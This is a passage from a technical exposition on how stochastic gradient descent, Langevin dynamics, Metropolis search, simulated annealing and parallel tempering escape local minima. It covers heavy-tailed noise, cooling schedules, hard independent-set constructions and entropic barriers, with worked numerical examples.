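Heat would make all three barriers equally hard to cross. SGD leaves the bad minimum almost at once and almost never leaves the good one. With 42 or more sharp directions, the exponent in this example would be zero or negative, which Mori and colleagues interpret as instability. SGD should therefore also avoid minima with many sharp directions.

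At a minimum with zero loss, the noise disappears. Each example's squared error is at its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero, and so is the gradient of any minibatch. A search that lands exactly there never moves again, though Kramers' formula with a constant temperature would wrongly predict an eventual escape. Azizian and colleagues recount a related theorem by Stephan Wojtowytsch that if the noise is strong enough everywhere else, SGD almost surely reaches the neighbourhood of a zero-loss minimum, gets trapped and converges.

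Mori and colleagues measured the noise while training a fully connected network on images of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the relation was less clear, and at very low loss the noise fell as the square of the loss. If the square relation holds throughout a well, the same change of clock gives a barrier of 1/f(a) − 1/f(s), which grows without limit as f(a), the loss at the minimum, approaches zero.

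Mori and colleagues also tested the escape formula on a network with ten hidden units that classifies digits as odd or even. After training it to a loss of about 0.035, they measured how long SGD took to exceed various multiples of that loss, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed a power law. The measured top curvature of 95.6 and n = 9 gave the right exponent, but they chose n to fit the data, and the Hessian suggests only that n is near 10. The experiment supports the rule for how hard it is for SGD to climb to a higher loss, but as in the network tests by Xie and colleagues, nobody checked whether the search crossed a saddle.

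### When the steps are not small

All these formulas treat SGD as continuous motion, which works only when ηh is small. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the case of finite steps in a quadratic bowl. One step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh and adds a kick of variance η²C. In the long run the variance v of the displacement must reproduce itself, so v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²C, which gives

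v = ηC / ( h(2 − ηh) )

The continuous approximation gives a variance of ηC/(2h). The true variance is 5% larger at ηh = 0.1, twice as large at ηh = 1 and 20 times as large at ηh = 1.9. It becomes infinite at ηh = 2, where noiseless descent also becomes unstable. With small steps, momentum that keeps 90% of the previous step multiplies the variance by ten.

Larger fluctuations make escape easier. In the exponent of the formula by Xie and colleagues, Liu and colleagues replace s/h_a with

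s(1 − ηh_a/2)/h_a

and they also multiply the escape rate by √(2/(2 − ηh_a)) and a factor that is close to 1 for high barriers. For the running example with a step size of 0.1, a batch size of 4 and s = ½, the correction reduces the escape time from 430,000 to about 68,000 time units.

To test this, Liu and colleagues multiplied the whole loss by a constant r. This multiplies the barrier and the curvatures by the same factor, so the continuous formula predicts that the escape rate divided by |h_b| stays the same. In the experiment it rose with r, as the corrected formula predicts. But the corrected curve matched the measurements only after they multiplied it by a fitted constant, so the formula predicts the trend but not the absolute rate.

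### Rare large jumps

So far the kicks have been roughly Gaussian, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If their distribution instead has heavy tails, the probability of a kick larger than w falls only as a power of w:

P(kick > w) ∝ w^(−α)

The number α is the tail index. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the usual central limit theorem, by which averages of many random numbers become Gaussian, no longer applies. The averages instead approach α-stable distributions, which keep the heavy tail.

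Under Gaussian noise, a search has to climb the barrier through many small kicks. With heavy tails, one big kick can carry it across in a single jump. It only has to wait for a jump longer than the distance w to the edge of the basin. For weak noise of scale ε, this takes a time proportional to

(w/ε)^α

The escape time no longer depends on the height of the barrier. With α = 1.5, doubling a basin's width multiplies the escape time by 2.8, while making its walls ten times as high has no effect.

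Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that SGD prefers wide minima because its noise is heavy-tailed. They objected that explanations based on heat rely on the long-run distribution, which a large network could take exponentially many steps to reach. They also argued that escape under heat depends far more on the height of the barrier than on the width of the minimum. They estimated the noise's tail index for fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets. The noise looked strongly heavy-tailed in every configuration, and larger minibatches made little difference.

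Xie and colleagues replied that the estimates pool the noise of all the weights as if it came from one distribution. Suppose 1% of the weights have Gaussian noise 100 times as strong as the rest. About one value in 300 in the pooled sample then lies more than ten standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens with a single Gaussian. The sample looks heavy-tailed even though the noise of each weight is Gaussian. When they measured the noise across minibatches instead, it was close to Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. They left batches of about one example for future work.

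Other researchers reached mixed conclusions. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* that the variance is finite and that heavy tails appear when minibatches are too small for the central limit theorem to apply. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that the noise is neither Gaussian nor α-stable. A follow-up from Şimşekli's group, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), acknowledges that the noise can be Gaussian at the start of training with large batches, and that the cause of the heavy tails is unclear. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) repeats the warning about estimators and calls the question open. In one of its simulations, training without heavy-tailed noise nearly matched the test accuracy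 of real training, so heavy tails may not matter much for how well a network generalises.

Newer measurements on language models make heavy tails look more plausible there:

| Source | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) | nanoGPT | Heavy tails across minibatches |
| *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) | Pythia architecture, 70 million parameters | Consistent with α of about 1.5 |
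| *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) | nanochat, 287 million parameters | α near 2 in attention layers, 1.18 to 1.27 in one type of feed-forward matrix |

The nanochat figures suggest that a single tail index is too crude for a whole network. But they pool the entries within each weight matrix, so the objection by Xie and colleagues also applies to them. The nanoGPT experiment partly answers that objection by sampling the noise across minibatches. The noise is probably close to Gaussian in small image networks with ordinary batch sizes and heavier-tailed in at least some parts of language models.

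Even a clear power law would not settle whether SGD jumps out of basins. With finitely many examples, the gradient error at any given point has a maximum size, so its variance cannot be infinite. SGD also multiplies each error by the small step size. With η = 0.01, jumping from the local minimum of the running example to the barrier top in one step would take a gradient error of about 92.

### The costliest trap

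A search that leaves one basin may only land in another, so the time to reach the global minimum depends on the whole landscape. Azizian and colleagues proved that, for small step sizes, the mean number of steps is approximately

exp(E/η)

More precisely, for any small margin ε, the time lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η). The number E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. E is zero for every starting point exactly when all local minima are global, and the time then grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η.

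E is computed from a graph with one node for each connected set of stationary points. The edge between two nodes is weighted by the smallest action of any path between them, as in large-deviation theory. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction, descending requires no action and climbing by Δf requires 2Δf/σ². Dividing by η gives Δf/T at the effective temperature T = ησ²/2, so a single barrier gives the same exponent as Kramers' formula.

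The theorem covers noise that varies from place to place, including minibatch noise, but it excludes heavy tails. It also requires some noise everywhere, which rules out zero-loss minima, and the noise must be able to carry the search between any two nodes. The last condition can fail, for example when the a_i in the tilted running example are all +1 or −1. The slope between the local minimum and the barrier top reaches 1.34, but no minibatch can push uphill with a force greater than 1. With small steps, a search in the worse well therefore never gets below x = 0.79.

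Azizian and colleagues tested the result on the three-hump camel, the two-variable function whose basins they plotted. They started SGD near the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side and a third minimum on the other, which is a trap because it lies lower than the starting one. For each step size η, they made 500 runs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50 and counted the steps needed to come within 0.01 of the global minimum. The theory predicts that the logarithm of this time grows linearly with 1/η, and it gives the slope of the line but not its height. A line fitted freely had an R² of 0.99, and one with its slope fixed by the theory had an R² of 0.97.

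That slope comes from the climb out of the trap, from the third minimum to the pass that leads to the global one. The climb on the direct route from the starting point is smaller, but it doesn't determine the mean. A simpler landscape with made-up heights shows why. The starting minimum has a loss of 0, the pass to the goal 1, the pass to the trap 1.2 and the trap −1. At T = 0.1, and leaving out prefactors, about seven runs in eight go straight to the goal after roughly 20,000 time units. The rest first fall into the trap, and the climb of 2.2 back out takes about 3.6 billion time units. The mean over all runs is about 485 million, or exp(2/0.1), where 2 is the climb from the trap to the pass that leads to the goal.

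The height of the pass into the trap doesn't affect this exponent, because a higher pass makes runs less likely to fall in but keeps those that do there longer, and the two effects cancel. The times in the camel experiment also formed two clusters, roughly one for runs that took the direct route and one for runs that visited the trap. In the simplified example, the median run takes only tens of thousands of time units, so restarting a search that has run much longer than that would avoid most of the delay.

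## Accepting worse moves in discrete search, and cooling slowly

Langevin dynamics and stochastic gradient descent make small random changes to continuous variables. A discrete search can't move part of the way to a neighbour, so it needs a different source of noise. It usually proposes moves at random and sometimes accepts one that raises the energy.

### The Metropolis rule

One step from a state i at temperature T goes as follows:

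1. Pick a neighbour j at random.
2. Compute the change in energy, Δ = E_j − E_i.
3. If Δ is zero or negative, move to j.
4. If Δ is positive, move to j with probability exp(−Δ/T). Otherwise stay at i and count that as a step.

Suppose the search proposes the move from i to j as often as the reverse, with probability q. If the states already follow the Boltzmann distribution, the flow from i to j in one step is

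(1/Z) exp(−E_i/T) · q · min(1, exp(−(E_j − E_i)/T)) = (q/Z) exp(−max(E_i, E_j)/T)

The right-hand side stays the same when i and j are swapped, so the flow from j back to i is equally large. This is detailed balance, which Langevin dynamics also obeys, and it leaves the Boltzmann distribution unchanged. For a search to approach this distribution from any starting state, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also require that it can reach every state from every other, and that its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed period longer than one step. Rejected moves normally satisfy the second condition because they keep the search in the same state for a step.

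If some moves are more likely to be proposed than their reverses, the acceptance probability needs an extra factor, the ratio of the reverse proposal probability to the forward one. The same correction works in continuous problems, where it removes the error that finite steps introduce into Langevin dynamics. Chok and Petzinna (2026) use it in *Constrained Dikin-Langevin Diffusion for Polyhedra* to sample inside a region with flat sides, and they reject any proposal that would land outside.

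### Five states on a line

Take five states in a line, with energies 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0. The search proposes a step left or right with equal probability, and stays where it is if the step would take it off either end. Each state is named by its energy, so "state 2" is the third in the line.

States 1 and 2 are local minima, and state 0 is the global minimum. From state 2, the search can reach a lower state by climbing to 3 and dropping to 1, so the depth of state 2 is 3 − 2 = 1. From state 1, the search must climb to 4 to reach the only lower state, 0, so the depth of state 1 is 4 − 1 = 3.

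To escape from state 1, the search must first accept the climb to 3, which has probability exp(−2/T). Half the time it then moves on to state 2, where it must accept a second climb of 2 to reach state 4. It stays in state 2 for roughly exp(1/T) steps before falling back to 1, and it can try the climb to 4 throughout that time. These repeated tries raise the chance of success per escape attempt from order exp(−4/T), the product of the two climb probabilities, to order exp(−3/T). The escape time therefore scales as exp(3/T).

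The same scaling holds on any landscape with a fixed number of states. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the highest state on the best route out is exp(−depth/T) times as probable as the minimum. The search must pass through a state this rarely occupied to escape, so escape takes a time of order exp(depth/T).

On the line, with x = exp(1/T), the mean number of steps to reach state 0 is exactly 4x³ + 8x² + 4x + 4 from state 1 and 4x³ + 4x² + 4x + 2 from state 2.

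| T | exp(3/T) | Mean steps from 1 to 0 | Mean steps from 2 to 0 | Long-run share of time at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 154 | 123 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 2,084 | 1,864 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 163,000 | 675,000 | 663,000 | 98% |

Starting in state 2, the shallower trap, hardly helps, even though the optimum, state 0, is only two moves away. The barrier to state 1, the deeper trap, is lower than the barrier to state 0, so the search usually falls into state 1 before it finds the optimum. This happens in 88% of runs at T = 0.5 and in 98% at T = 0.25.

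The number of exits also matters. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that the chance of escaping along any particular path is at most exp(−depth/T) per trial, but a large number of paths can make the total substantial. Ramachandran and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Metropolis Random Walks Escape Deep Basins Faster in Higher Dimensions*, worked this out for a basin on a D-dimensional grid, where the energy of a point is the size of its largest coordinate. The mean time to climb from the centre to height N scales as

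exp(N/T) / N^(D−1)

because the number of ways over the rim grows as N^(D−1). Their formula for a simplified version of the walk gives an escape about 60 times faster in three dimensions than in one, at T = 1 and N = 20. That is a real saving, but exp(N/T) is then 485 million.

### How slowly the temperature must fall

The table shows the same trade-off as for Langevin dynamics. A hot search reaches the optimum sooner, but a cold one stays there. Simulated annealing therefore starts hot and lowers the temperature during the run.

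In 1988 Bruce Hajek settled how slow the cooling has to be, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. Let d* be the greatest depth of any local minimum that isn't global, and let T_k be the temperature at step k, falling towards zero. The probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when

Σ exp(−d*/T_k) = ∞

For the schedule T_k = c/log(k + 1), each term of the sum is (k + 1)^(−d*/c). The sum diverges exactly when d*/c ≤ 1, so annealing converges exactly when c ≥ d*.

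Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the condition by treating each term as the chance that one attempt to leave the deepest trap succeeds. If the sum is infinite, the search keeps succeeding however late it is in the run. If the sum is finite, the successes eventually stop, and a search that is in the trap by then may stay there forever. (Their measure, the climb to a global minimum, gives state 2 a value of 2 instead of 1, but the largest value on the line is 3 either way.)

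With c = 2 on the line, a search that is in state 1 after 10,000 steps has about a 0.5% chance of ever reaching the optimum. With c = 3, it will eventually reach the optimum, but slowly. The success rate at step k is about 1/(4k), so the run must be 16 times as long to halve the chance that the search is still stuck.

It also takes a long time to get cold. With c = 3, the temperature reaches T at step exp(3/T):

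| Temperature | Steps to reach it | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | under a millisecond |
| 0.25 | 160,000 | 0.16 seconds |
| 0.1 | 10¹³ | 4 months |
| 0.05 | 10²⁶ | 3.6 trillion years |

The first two step counts are the same as the escape factors for state 1 because, at the critical rate of cooling, the search takes about as long to cool to a given temperature as it needs to escape at that temperature. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make this precise by replacing the smooth schedule with stages. Stage k has temperature 1/k and lasts exp(c · k) steps, while the search needs about exp(d* · k) steps to settle into the Boltzmann distribution. With d* = 3, the stage at T = 0.1 lasts about 150 times as long as it needs to if c = 3.5, but less than 1% as long as it needs to if c = 2.5.

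### What faster cooling gives up

Checking all five states takes only five evaluations, far fewer than 10¹³ steps. For large problems, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in the convergence results are often much larger than the number of states, so the analysis can't establish that annealing beats exhaustive search. They add that if the search remembers the best state it has visited, the bound for logarithmic cooling looks worse than the bound for a fixed temperature. After t steps, the chance of never having visited an optimum is at most of order t^(−a) with logarithmic cooling and at most of order exp(−bt) at a fixed temperature, for some positive constants a and b. The exponential bound holds even at infinite temperature, where the search is a random walk that ignores the energy. They take this as evidence that such long-run bounds are largely irrelevant in practice,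 not as a reason to prefer random walks.

Software therefore usually also offers faster schedules. *A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits* (2026) includes four. The last column below applies them to the line, with a starting constant of T₀ = 3 and, for exponential cooling, a factor of 0.999 per step.

| Schedule | Temperature at step i | Steps to reach T = 0.1 |
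|---|---|---|
| Constant | T₀ | never |
| Exponential | T₀ rⁱ | 3,400 |
| Slow | T₀/log(i + 1) | 10¹³ |
| Fast | T₀/(i + 1) | 29 |

The exponential and fast schedules allow a run to finish, but both make Hajek's sum finite for any positive depth, so a single run is not guaranteed to end at the optimum, however long it goes on.

On the line, the exponential schedule keeps the probabilities close to the Boltzmann distribution at high temperatures. Around T = 0.7, crossings between state 1 and state 0 become too rare for the probabilities to keep following it, and they freeze. Roughly a quarter of runs end in state 1. Cooling ten times more slowly, with a factor of 0.9999, only reduces this to about one in eight. Ten independent runs of the faster schedule take the same 34,000 steps in total as one slower run, and the chance that all ten end in state 1 is about one in a million.

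That arithmetic explains much of current practice. *Quantum and classical approaches to the optimization of highway platooning* (2026), which pairs up vehicles that could save fuel by driving close together, uses a typical set-up: single-bit flips, an exponential (geometric) cooling schedule and several random restarts. If each run is very unlikely to succeed, cooling more slowly may be a better use of the time than restarting.

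The early evidence on real problems was mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise a large study by David Johnson, Cecilia Aragon and colleagues, who used geometric cooling throughout:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Splitting a graph into two parts | At best about 5% better than traditional methods given the same time; worse on some structured graphs |
| Colouring a graph with few colours | As good as the best specialised method, but considerably slower |
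| Travelling salesman | Better than repeated local search with small moves; consistently worse than the Lin–Kernighan method |

Lin–Kernighan is related to the chain-of-changes method described earlier, but sets the chain's length as it runs. On the travelling salesman problem, a good choice of moves helped more than thermal noise. The cooling schedule also mattered. In another study that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis cite, three schedules for graph partitioning gave results that differed by up to 10%.

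In 1992, it was an open question whether the temperature needs to fall at all, and they knew of no convincing theoretical argument for cooling over a well-chosen constant temperature. Klaus Meer later gave a partial answer. As Chen and colleagues recount, he showed that on one family of travelling salesman problems, the Metropolis rule at a fixed temperature takes exponential time to find the best tour, while annealing with a suitable schedule takes polynomial time.

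Even one change of temperature can help. Ramachandran and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Escaping Local Minima*, derived the exact mean escape time for a one-dimensional valley with straight sides, then simulated a search that starts in a poor valley at T = 10 and switches to T = 3. Switching too early leaves the search in the poor valley, and switching too late wastes time on uphill moves in the good one. The best switching time increased roughly quadratically with the predicted escape time. Nobody knows the escape time of a real problem in advance, so the formula is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for choosing when to switch.

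### Cooling a continuous search

Logarithmic cooling carries over to Langevin dynamics almost unchanged. The temperature at time t is T = c/log(t + t₀), where t₀ is a constant that keeps the starting temperature finite. If c exceeds the critical depth d*, the loss converges in probability to its global minimum. *Global Convergence of Third-Order Langevin Dynamics for Non-Convex Optimization via Simulated Annealing* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) traces this theory to 1980s work on diffusions.

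The tilted double well of the running example has a critical depth of 0.81. As before, the theory applies only if the well's outer walls become parabolas. Cooling at the critical rate reaches T = 0.1 after about 3,300 time units and T = 0.05 after about 11 million. These times are close to the escape times at those temperatures.

Convergence rates are slow even in this small example. Wang and Zhu bound the probability that the loss is still more than δ above its minimum at time t. It falls at least as fast as t^(−r), apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, where

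r = min( δ/c, ½(1 − d*/c) )

The first term comes from the Boltzmann distribution, which at temperature T leaves a share of about exp(−δ/T) above that level. The second reflects how closely the search can follow the distribution as it cools. Raising c shrinks the first term and increases the second, so the best choice is c = d* + 2δ. For the running example with δ = 0.1, that gives c = 1.01 and r of about 0.1. Cutting the failure probability tenfold then takes about 10¹⁰ times as long.

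By Kontoyiannis and Meyn's estimate, annealing the running example to an accuracy of 0.1 with a one-in-a-million chance of failure takes a time of order 10⁴⁸, compared with about 33,000 for three fixed-temperature searches and a final descent.

Adding momentum is one way to speed up the search. Underdamped Langevin dynamics gives the search a velocity v, and the noise pushes the velocity instead of the position. Third-order dynamics adds another variable, z, between the noise and the velocity:

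dx = v dt

dv = (−∇f + λz) dt

dz = (−λv − γz) dt + √(2γT) dW

Here λ and γ are positive constants. At a fixed temperature, x still follows the Boltzmann distribution. But the noise passes through z and v before it reaches x, so the path of x is much smoother and a computer can simulate it with larger steps.

Wang and Zhu proved that third-order dynamics also converges under logarithmic cooling with c > d*. In continuous time, its guaranteed exponent r is the same as for underdamped dynamics, and the critical depth has not changed either. The gain is in the number of steps. After k steps, the failure probability falls as a power of k, and that power is the following multiple of r:

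| Method | Guaranteed multiple of r | With d*/c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Langevin, ordinary steps | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Underdamped, simple scheme | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Underdamped, UBU scheme | 3/(4 + d*/c) | 0.63 |
| Third-order, midpoint scheme | 4/(5 + d*/c) | 0.69 |

For the running example, the guarantees imply that cutting the failure probability tenfold takes about 10²⁰ times as many steps with plain Langevin dynamics and about 10¹⁵ times as many with the third-order method. The third-order method is a large improvement but is still impractical for high confidence. Wang and Zhu caution that they are comparing proved guarantees, which may not reflect how the methods actually rank.

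Their experiments are consistent with this. On a tilted double well, the third-order method ended in the right place more often than UBU, for the same simulated time and for the same number of gradient evaluations. It also had the highest estimated success rate on two small neural networks, with 88 and 248 parameters. Both methods with momentum clearly beat plain Langevin dynamics on those networks, but the difference between them is less certain.

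### Parallel tempering

Annealing uses high temperatures only at the start. If the search settles in the wrong basin as it cools, it has no way to warm up again. Parallel tempering runs hot and cold searches side by side and lets them exchange states. Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced the idea in 1986 for simulations of disordered magnets.

Each copy follows the Metropolis rule at its own fixed temperature. From time to time, the algorithm proposes that two copies swap their states. If the copy at temperature T₁ has energy E₁ and the copy at T₂ has energy E₂, it accepts the swap with probability

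min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(E₁ − E₂)])

This is the Metropolis rule applied to the pair. The joint probability of the two copies should be proportional to exp(−E₁/T₁ − E₂/T₂). A swap exchanges the two energies, so dividing the new weight by the old one gives the exponential above. Swaps therefore obey detailed balance, and each copy keeps the Boltzmann distribution for its own temperature.

Suppose one copy runs on the five-state line at T = 0.25 and another at T = 1. If the cold copy is stuck in state 1 when the hot copy is in state 0, the exponent is (4 − 1)(1 − 0) = 3, so the algorithm always accepts the swap, and the cold copy reaches the optimum without having to cross the barrier. The reverse swap is accepted with probability exp(−3), or 5%. The hot copy takes about 154 steps on average to get from state 1 to state 0, so with frequent swaps the cold copy should typically find the optimum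 within a few hundred steps, compared with 675,000 on its own. In the long run, the cold copy still spends 98% of its time at the optimum.

With many variables, two temperatures are rarely enough. If d variables each contribute a quadratic term to the energy, the mean energy at temperature T is dT/2. A copy at temperature (1 + g)T then typically has dgT/2 more energy than a copy at T, and a swap between them has a probability of about exp(−dg²/2). To keep this probability from becoming tiny, g must be of order 1/√d. For 10,000 variables, a gap of about 1.4% between neighboring temperatures works, so covering a tenfold range takes about 160 copies.

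States then drift up and down this ladder at random, so moving from one end to the other takes on the order of 160², or about 26,000, swaps. The method replaces one rare crossing with many ordinary steps. This helps if the barrier is high and the hot copies can find the right region, but not if they rarely go there.

Chok and Petzinna run several cooling Langevin searches together and regularly resample them, which duplicates searches with a low loss and tends to remove the others. In their tests, this escaped poor basins more reliably than independent runs did. However, all the searches may end up in one good basin before any of them has found the best one.

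### Problems that defeat every schedule

Hajek's theorem guarantees that annealing eventually succeeds, but it gives little information about what annealing can do in a reasonable time. Showing that annealing mixes slowly, meaning that it takes a long time to approach the Boltzmann distribution, isn't enough to prove that it finds an optimum slowly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a complete bipartite graph with two equal sides, where a search for the largest independent set mixes slowly but can still find an optimum quickly.

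Slow mixing also means only that some starting state is bad, but people usually start this search from the empty set. The usual proofs assume a fixed temperature, so they don't directly apply to annealing. Chen and colleagues therefore proved limits on the size of the sets that a search finds when it starts from the empty set.

At each step, the search picks a vertex at random and adds it if it can, or deletes it with probability exp(−1/T) if it is already in the set. Chen and colleagues showed that, for any ε between 0 and 1/3, there are graphs with about n vertices whose largest independent set has about n^(1−2ε) vertices. On these graphs, the search almost certainly finds no set larger than 2n^ε in polynomial time, or even in time exp(n^η) for some positive η. Ignoring constants, with a million vertices and ε = 0.1, the search would find a set of at most about 8 vertices, while the largest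 has about 63,000.

The result holds for every temperature schedule, including adaptive ones that react to what the search has found so far. It should also cover parallel tempering started from empty sets, because each state follows a form of adaptive schedule. As the state goes through swaps, its temperature rises and falls depending on its own history and on the other copies.

The construction starts with a bipartite graph with one side much larger than the other. The larger side is an independent set, and a search that picks vertices at random would normally find most of it. To prevent this, the construction replaces every vertex on the smaller side with a clique, a group of vertices that are all joined to one another. Each clique can contribute only one vertex to an independent set, but the cliques are so big that most random picks land in them. The search soon has a vertex from many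 of the cliques, and it can't add the neighbors of those vertices on the larger side.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve this, because it changes which moves the search accepts, and the problem is which moves it proposes. To empty a clique, the search must propose removing the one vertex it has chosen there, but it can refill an empty clique by proposing any vertex in it that nothing on the other side blocks. The search therefore usually refills a clique long before enough cliques are empty at once.

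Those graphs are hard for other methods too, since approximating the largest independent set within such a factor is NP-hard in general. Chen and colleagues also found failures on bipartite graphs, where linear programming finds the exact size of the optimum in polynomial time. They replaced each vertex of a suitable graph with a cloud of unconnected copies. Once the search has picked one vertex from a cloud, it is far more likely to add others than to delete the first, so it almost never empties a cloud. The search therefore behaves like a greedy algorithm that never removes a vertex, and on these graphs it finds only a vanishing share of the optimum, again under any schedule.

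Trees are easier still, because a simple greedy method finds the largest independent set in any tree. Chen and colleagues built a tree where annealing narrowly misses the largest set. A root is joined to k middle vertices, and each middle vertex is joined to one leaf. The largest set consists of the root and all k leaves. The search easily finds sets of size k by taking one vertex from each branch, but it can add the root only when no middle vertex is in the set.

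In about the first √k steps, the search picks up roughly √k/2 middle vertices. As long as the root stays out, a branch's middle vertex and leaf are interchangeable under the Metropolis rule, so at any later moment each of those branches has its middle vertex in the set with probability at least 1/4, whatever the temperatures have been. With a million branches, about 500 middle vertices enter early, and the chance that none of them is in the set at a given later moment is at most (3/4)^500, or less than 10⁻⁶². The final construction combines many copies of this tree to make failure almost certain, since the search would have to add every root to succeed.

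This proof requires a schedule fixed in advance. Whether an adaptive schedule could find the exact optimum on trees quickly is still open.

Missing the root loses only one vertex in k + 1. Chen and colleagues proved that on any tree, the Metropolis rule at a suitable constant temperature gets within any fixed margin of the optimum, such as 1%, in polynomial time with high probability. They cite the same pattern for maximum matching, which means pairing up as many neighbouring vertices as possible. Annealing can take exponential time to find the last few pairs, but the Metropolis rule gets within any fixed percentage of the optimum in polynomial time.

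## When there are many variables: entropy, glassy states and hard phases

On the graphs that Chen and colleagues built, annealing failed at every temperature because it rarely proposed the moves it needed. The height of an energy barrier can't explain this kind of failure. When a problem has many variables, a search may take exponentially long to find a way out that requires little or no climbing, because very few states lead to it.

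### Free energy and entropic barriers

The complete bipartite graph from the independent set problem gives an exact example. If its smaller side has 20 vertices, a search stuck with all of them in its set must remove all 20 to escape. This is an energy barrier of 20, so escape should take on the order of exp(20/T) steps.

That estimate ignores the number of sets the search can wander through before it happens to be empty. Write λ = exp(1/T). A set of k vertices has energy −k and therefore Boltzmann weight λ^k, and there are C(20, k) ways to choose k of the 20 vertices. The total weight of all the sets on the smaller side, including the empty one, is therefore

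Σ C(20, k) λ^k = (1 + λ)²⁰

The empty set has weight 1, so a Metropolis search that has settled on the smaller side is at the empty set for about one step in every (1 + λ)²⁰. Its escape time is of that order.

| T | Energy barrier alone, exp(20/T) | All sets counted, (1 + λ)²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 | 485 million | 255 billion |
| 2 | 22,000 | 290 million |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 million |

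At infinite temperature the search accepts every allowed move, so energy has no effect on which moves it makes. Each of the 20 vertices is then in the set half the time, and all of them are out at once only about one time in a million (2²⁰). With 100 vertices on the smaller side, the wait for all of them to be out at once would be about 10³⁰ steps.

Physicists combine energy and the number of states in one quantity, the free energy. For a group of states A it is

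F(A) = −T ln Σ exp(−E/T)

where the sum runs over the states in A. If the group contains m states that all have energy E, this becomes E − T ln m. The term ln m is the entropy, so a group has a low free energy if its states have low energy or if there are very many of them. At T = 1, for example, a search on the smaller side usually holds about 15 of the 20 vertices. Each set of 15 has 148 times less weight than the full set, but there are 15,504 of them.

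A free energy barrier is the free energy of the bottleneck minus that of the region the search has to leave. If its height is ΔF, the escape time is of order exp(ΔF/T). In the example, ΔF is 20T ln(1 + λ), which is 26.3 at T = 1 and approaches the energy barrier of 20 as T falls to zero. As T rises, ΔF/T falls towards 20 ln 2, or 13.9, and heating cannot reduce it below that value. A barrier that comes only from the scarcity of states at the bottleneck is called an entropic barrier.

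The width of the pass in the Eyring–Kramers formula is the same effect in a continuous problem.

### How noise can hide a single minimum

Koehler and Shin (2025) point out in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* that even a problem with only one minimum can have free energy barriers that trap a noisy search.

Suppose a search flips one of 100 switches at a time. Each switch turned on lowers the energy by 0.1 until 80 are on, and by 5 after that. The only local minimum is the state with every switch on, because turning on another switch always lowers the energy.

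At T = 0 the search turns switches on and never turns one off. From a random start it finishes in about 450 steps, most of them spent finding the last few switches. At T = 1 a gain of 0.1 is a tenth of the temperature, so the search turns switches off almost as readily as on. The number of switches that are on hovers around 52 and is exactly 80 in about one of every 130 million steps. Reaching the steep part of the landscape takes about a billion steps on average.

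The Boltzmann distribution at T = 1 nevertheless puts nearly all its weight close to the minimum. The search takes too long to get there because far more states have about half the switches on than have 80 on. Cooling to T = 0.05 removes the barrier, because the gain of 0.1 is then twice the temperature, and the search drifts past 80 without waiting.

### A window of useful temperatures

Many hard problems have traps at low temperatures and an entropic barrier at high ones, which leaves only a narrow range of workable temperatures in between. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023) studied an example in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics*. They gave each of N vertices one of five colours at random, then added edges at random between vertices of different colours. The search is given only the graph and has to recover the colours. The energy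 of a colouring is the number of edges whose ends have the same colour, so the hidden colouring has energy zero.

More edges make the task easier, because they rule out other colourings. In *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) report that a graph contains enough information to detect the hidden colouring once its mean degree, the average number of edges at a vertex, exceeds about 13.2. But they knew of no polynomial-time method that succeeds below a mean degree of 16. Physicists use the term "hard phase" for a range like this, where a solution exists but known algorithms can't find it in reasonable time.

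With a mean degree of 19, the problem is outside the hard phase. For large graphs, theory predicts three outcomes for a Metropolis search from a random start:

| Temperature | Where the search ends up |
|---|---|
| Above 0.491 | Random-looking colourings with no trace of the hidden one |
| 0.454 to 0.491 | Close to the hidden colouring |
| Below 0.454 | Trapped in unrelated colourings of fairly low energy |

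The upper limit follows from how information about the hidden colouring spreads between neighbours. Let x = exp(−1/T), which is the factor by which an edge with matching ends reduces a colouring's Boltzmann weight. Suppose that every vertex leans slightly towards its hidden colour. It pushes each neighbour away from that colour, and a calculation for small leans gives the strength of this push as (1 − x)/(4 + x) of the original lean. The neighbour has four possible wrong colours, so being pushed away from one of them strengthens its lean towards the right one by only a quarter of the push. With c neighbours, one round of influence multiplies the lean by

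c(1 − x) / (4(4 + x))

At T = 0, x is zero and the factor is c/16, so the lean grows only if the mean degree exceeds 16. For a mean degree of 19, the factor is 1.19 at T = 0, falls to 1 at T = 0.491 and is 0.69 at T = 1. Above T = 0.491, any chance resemblance to the hidden colouring therefore fades.

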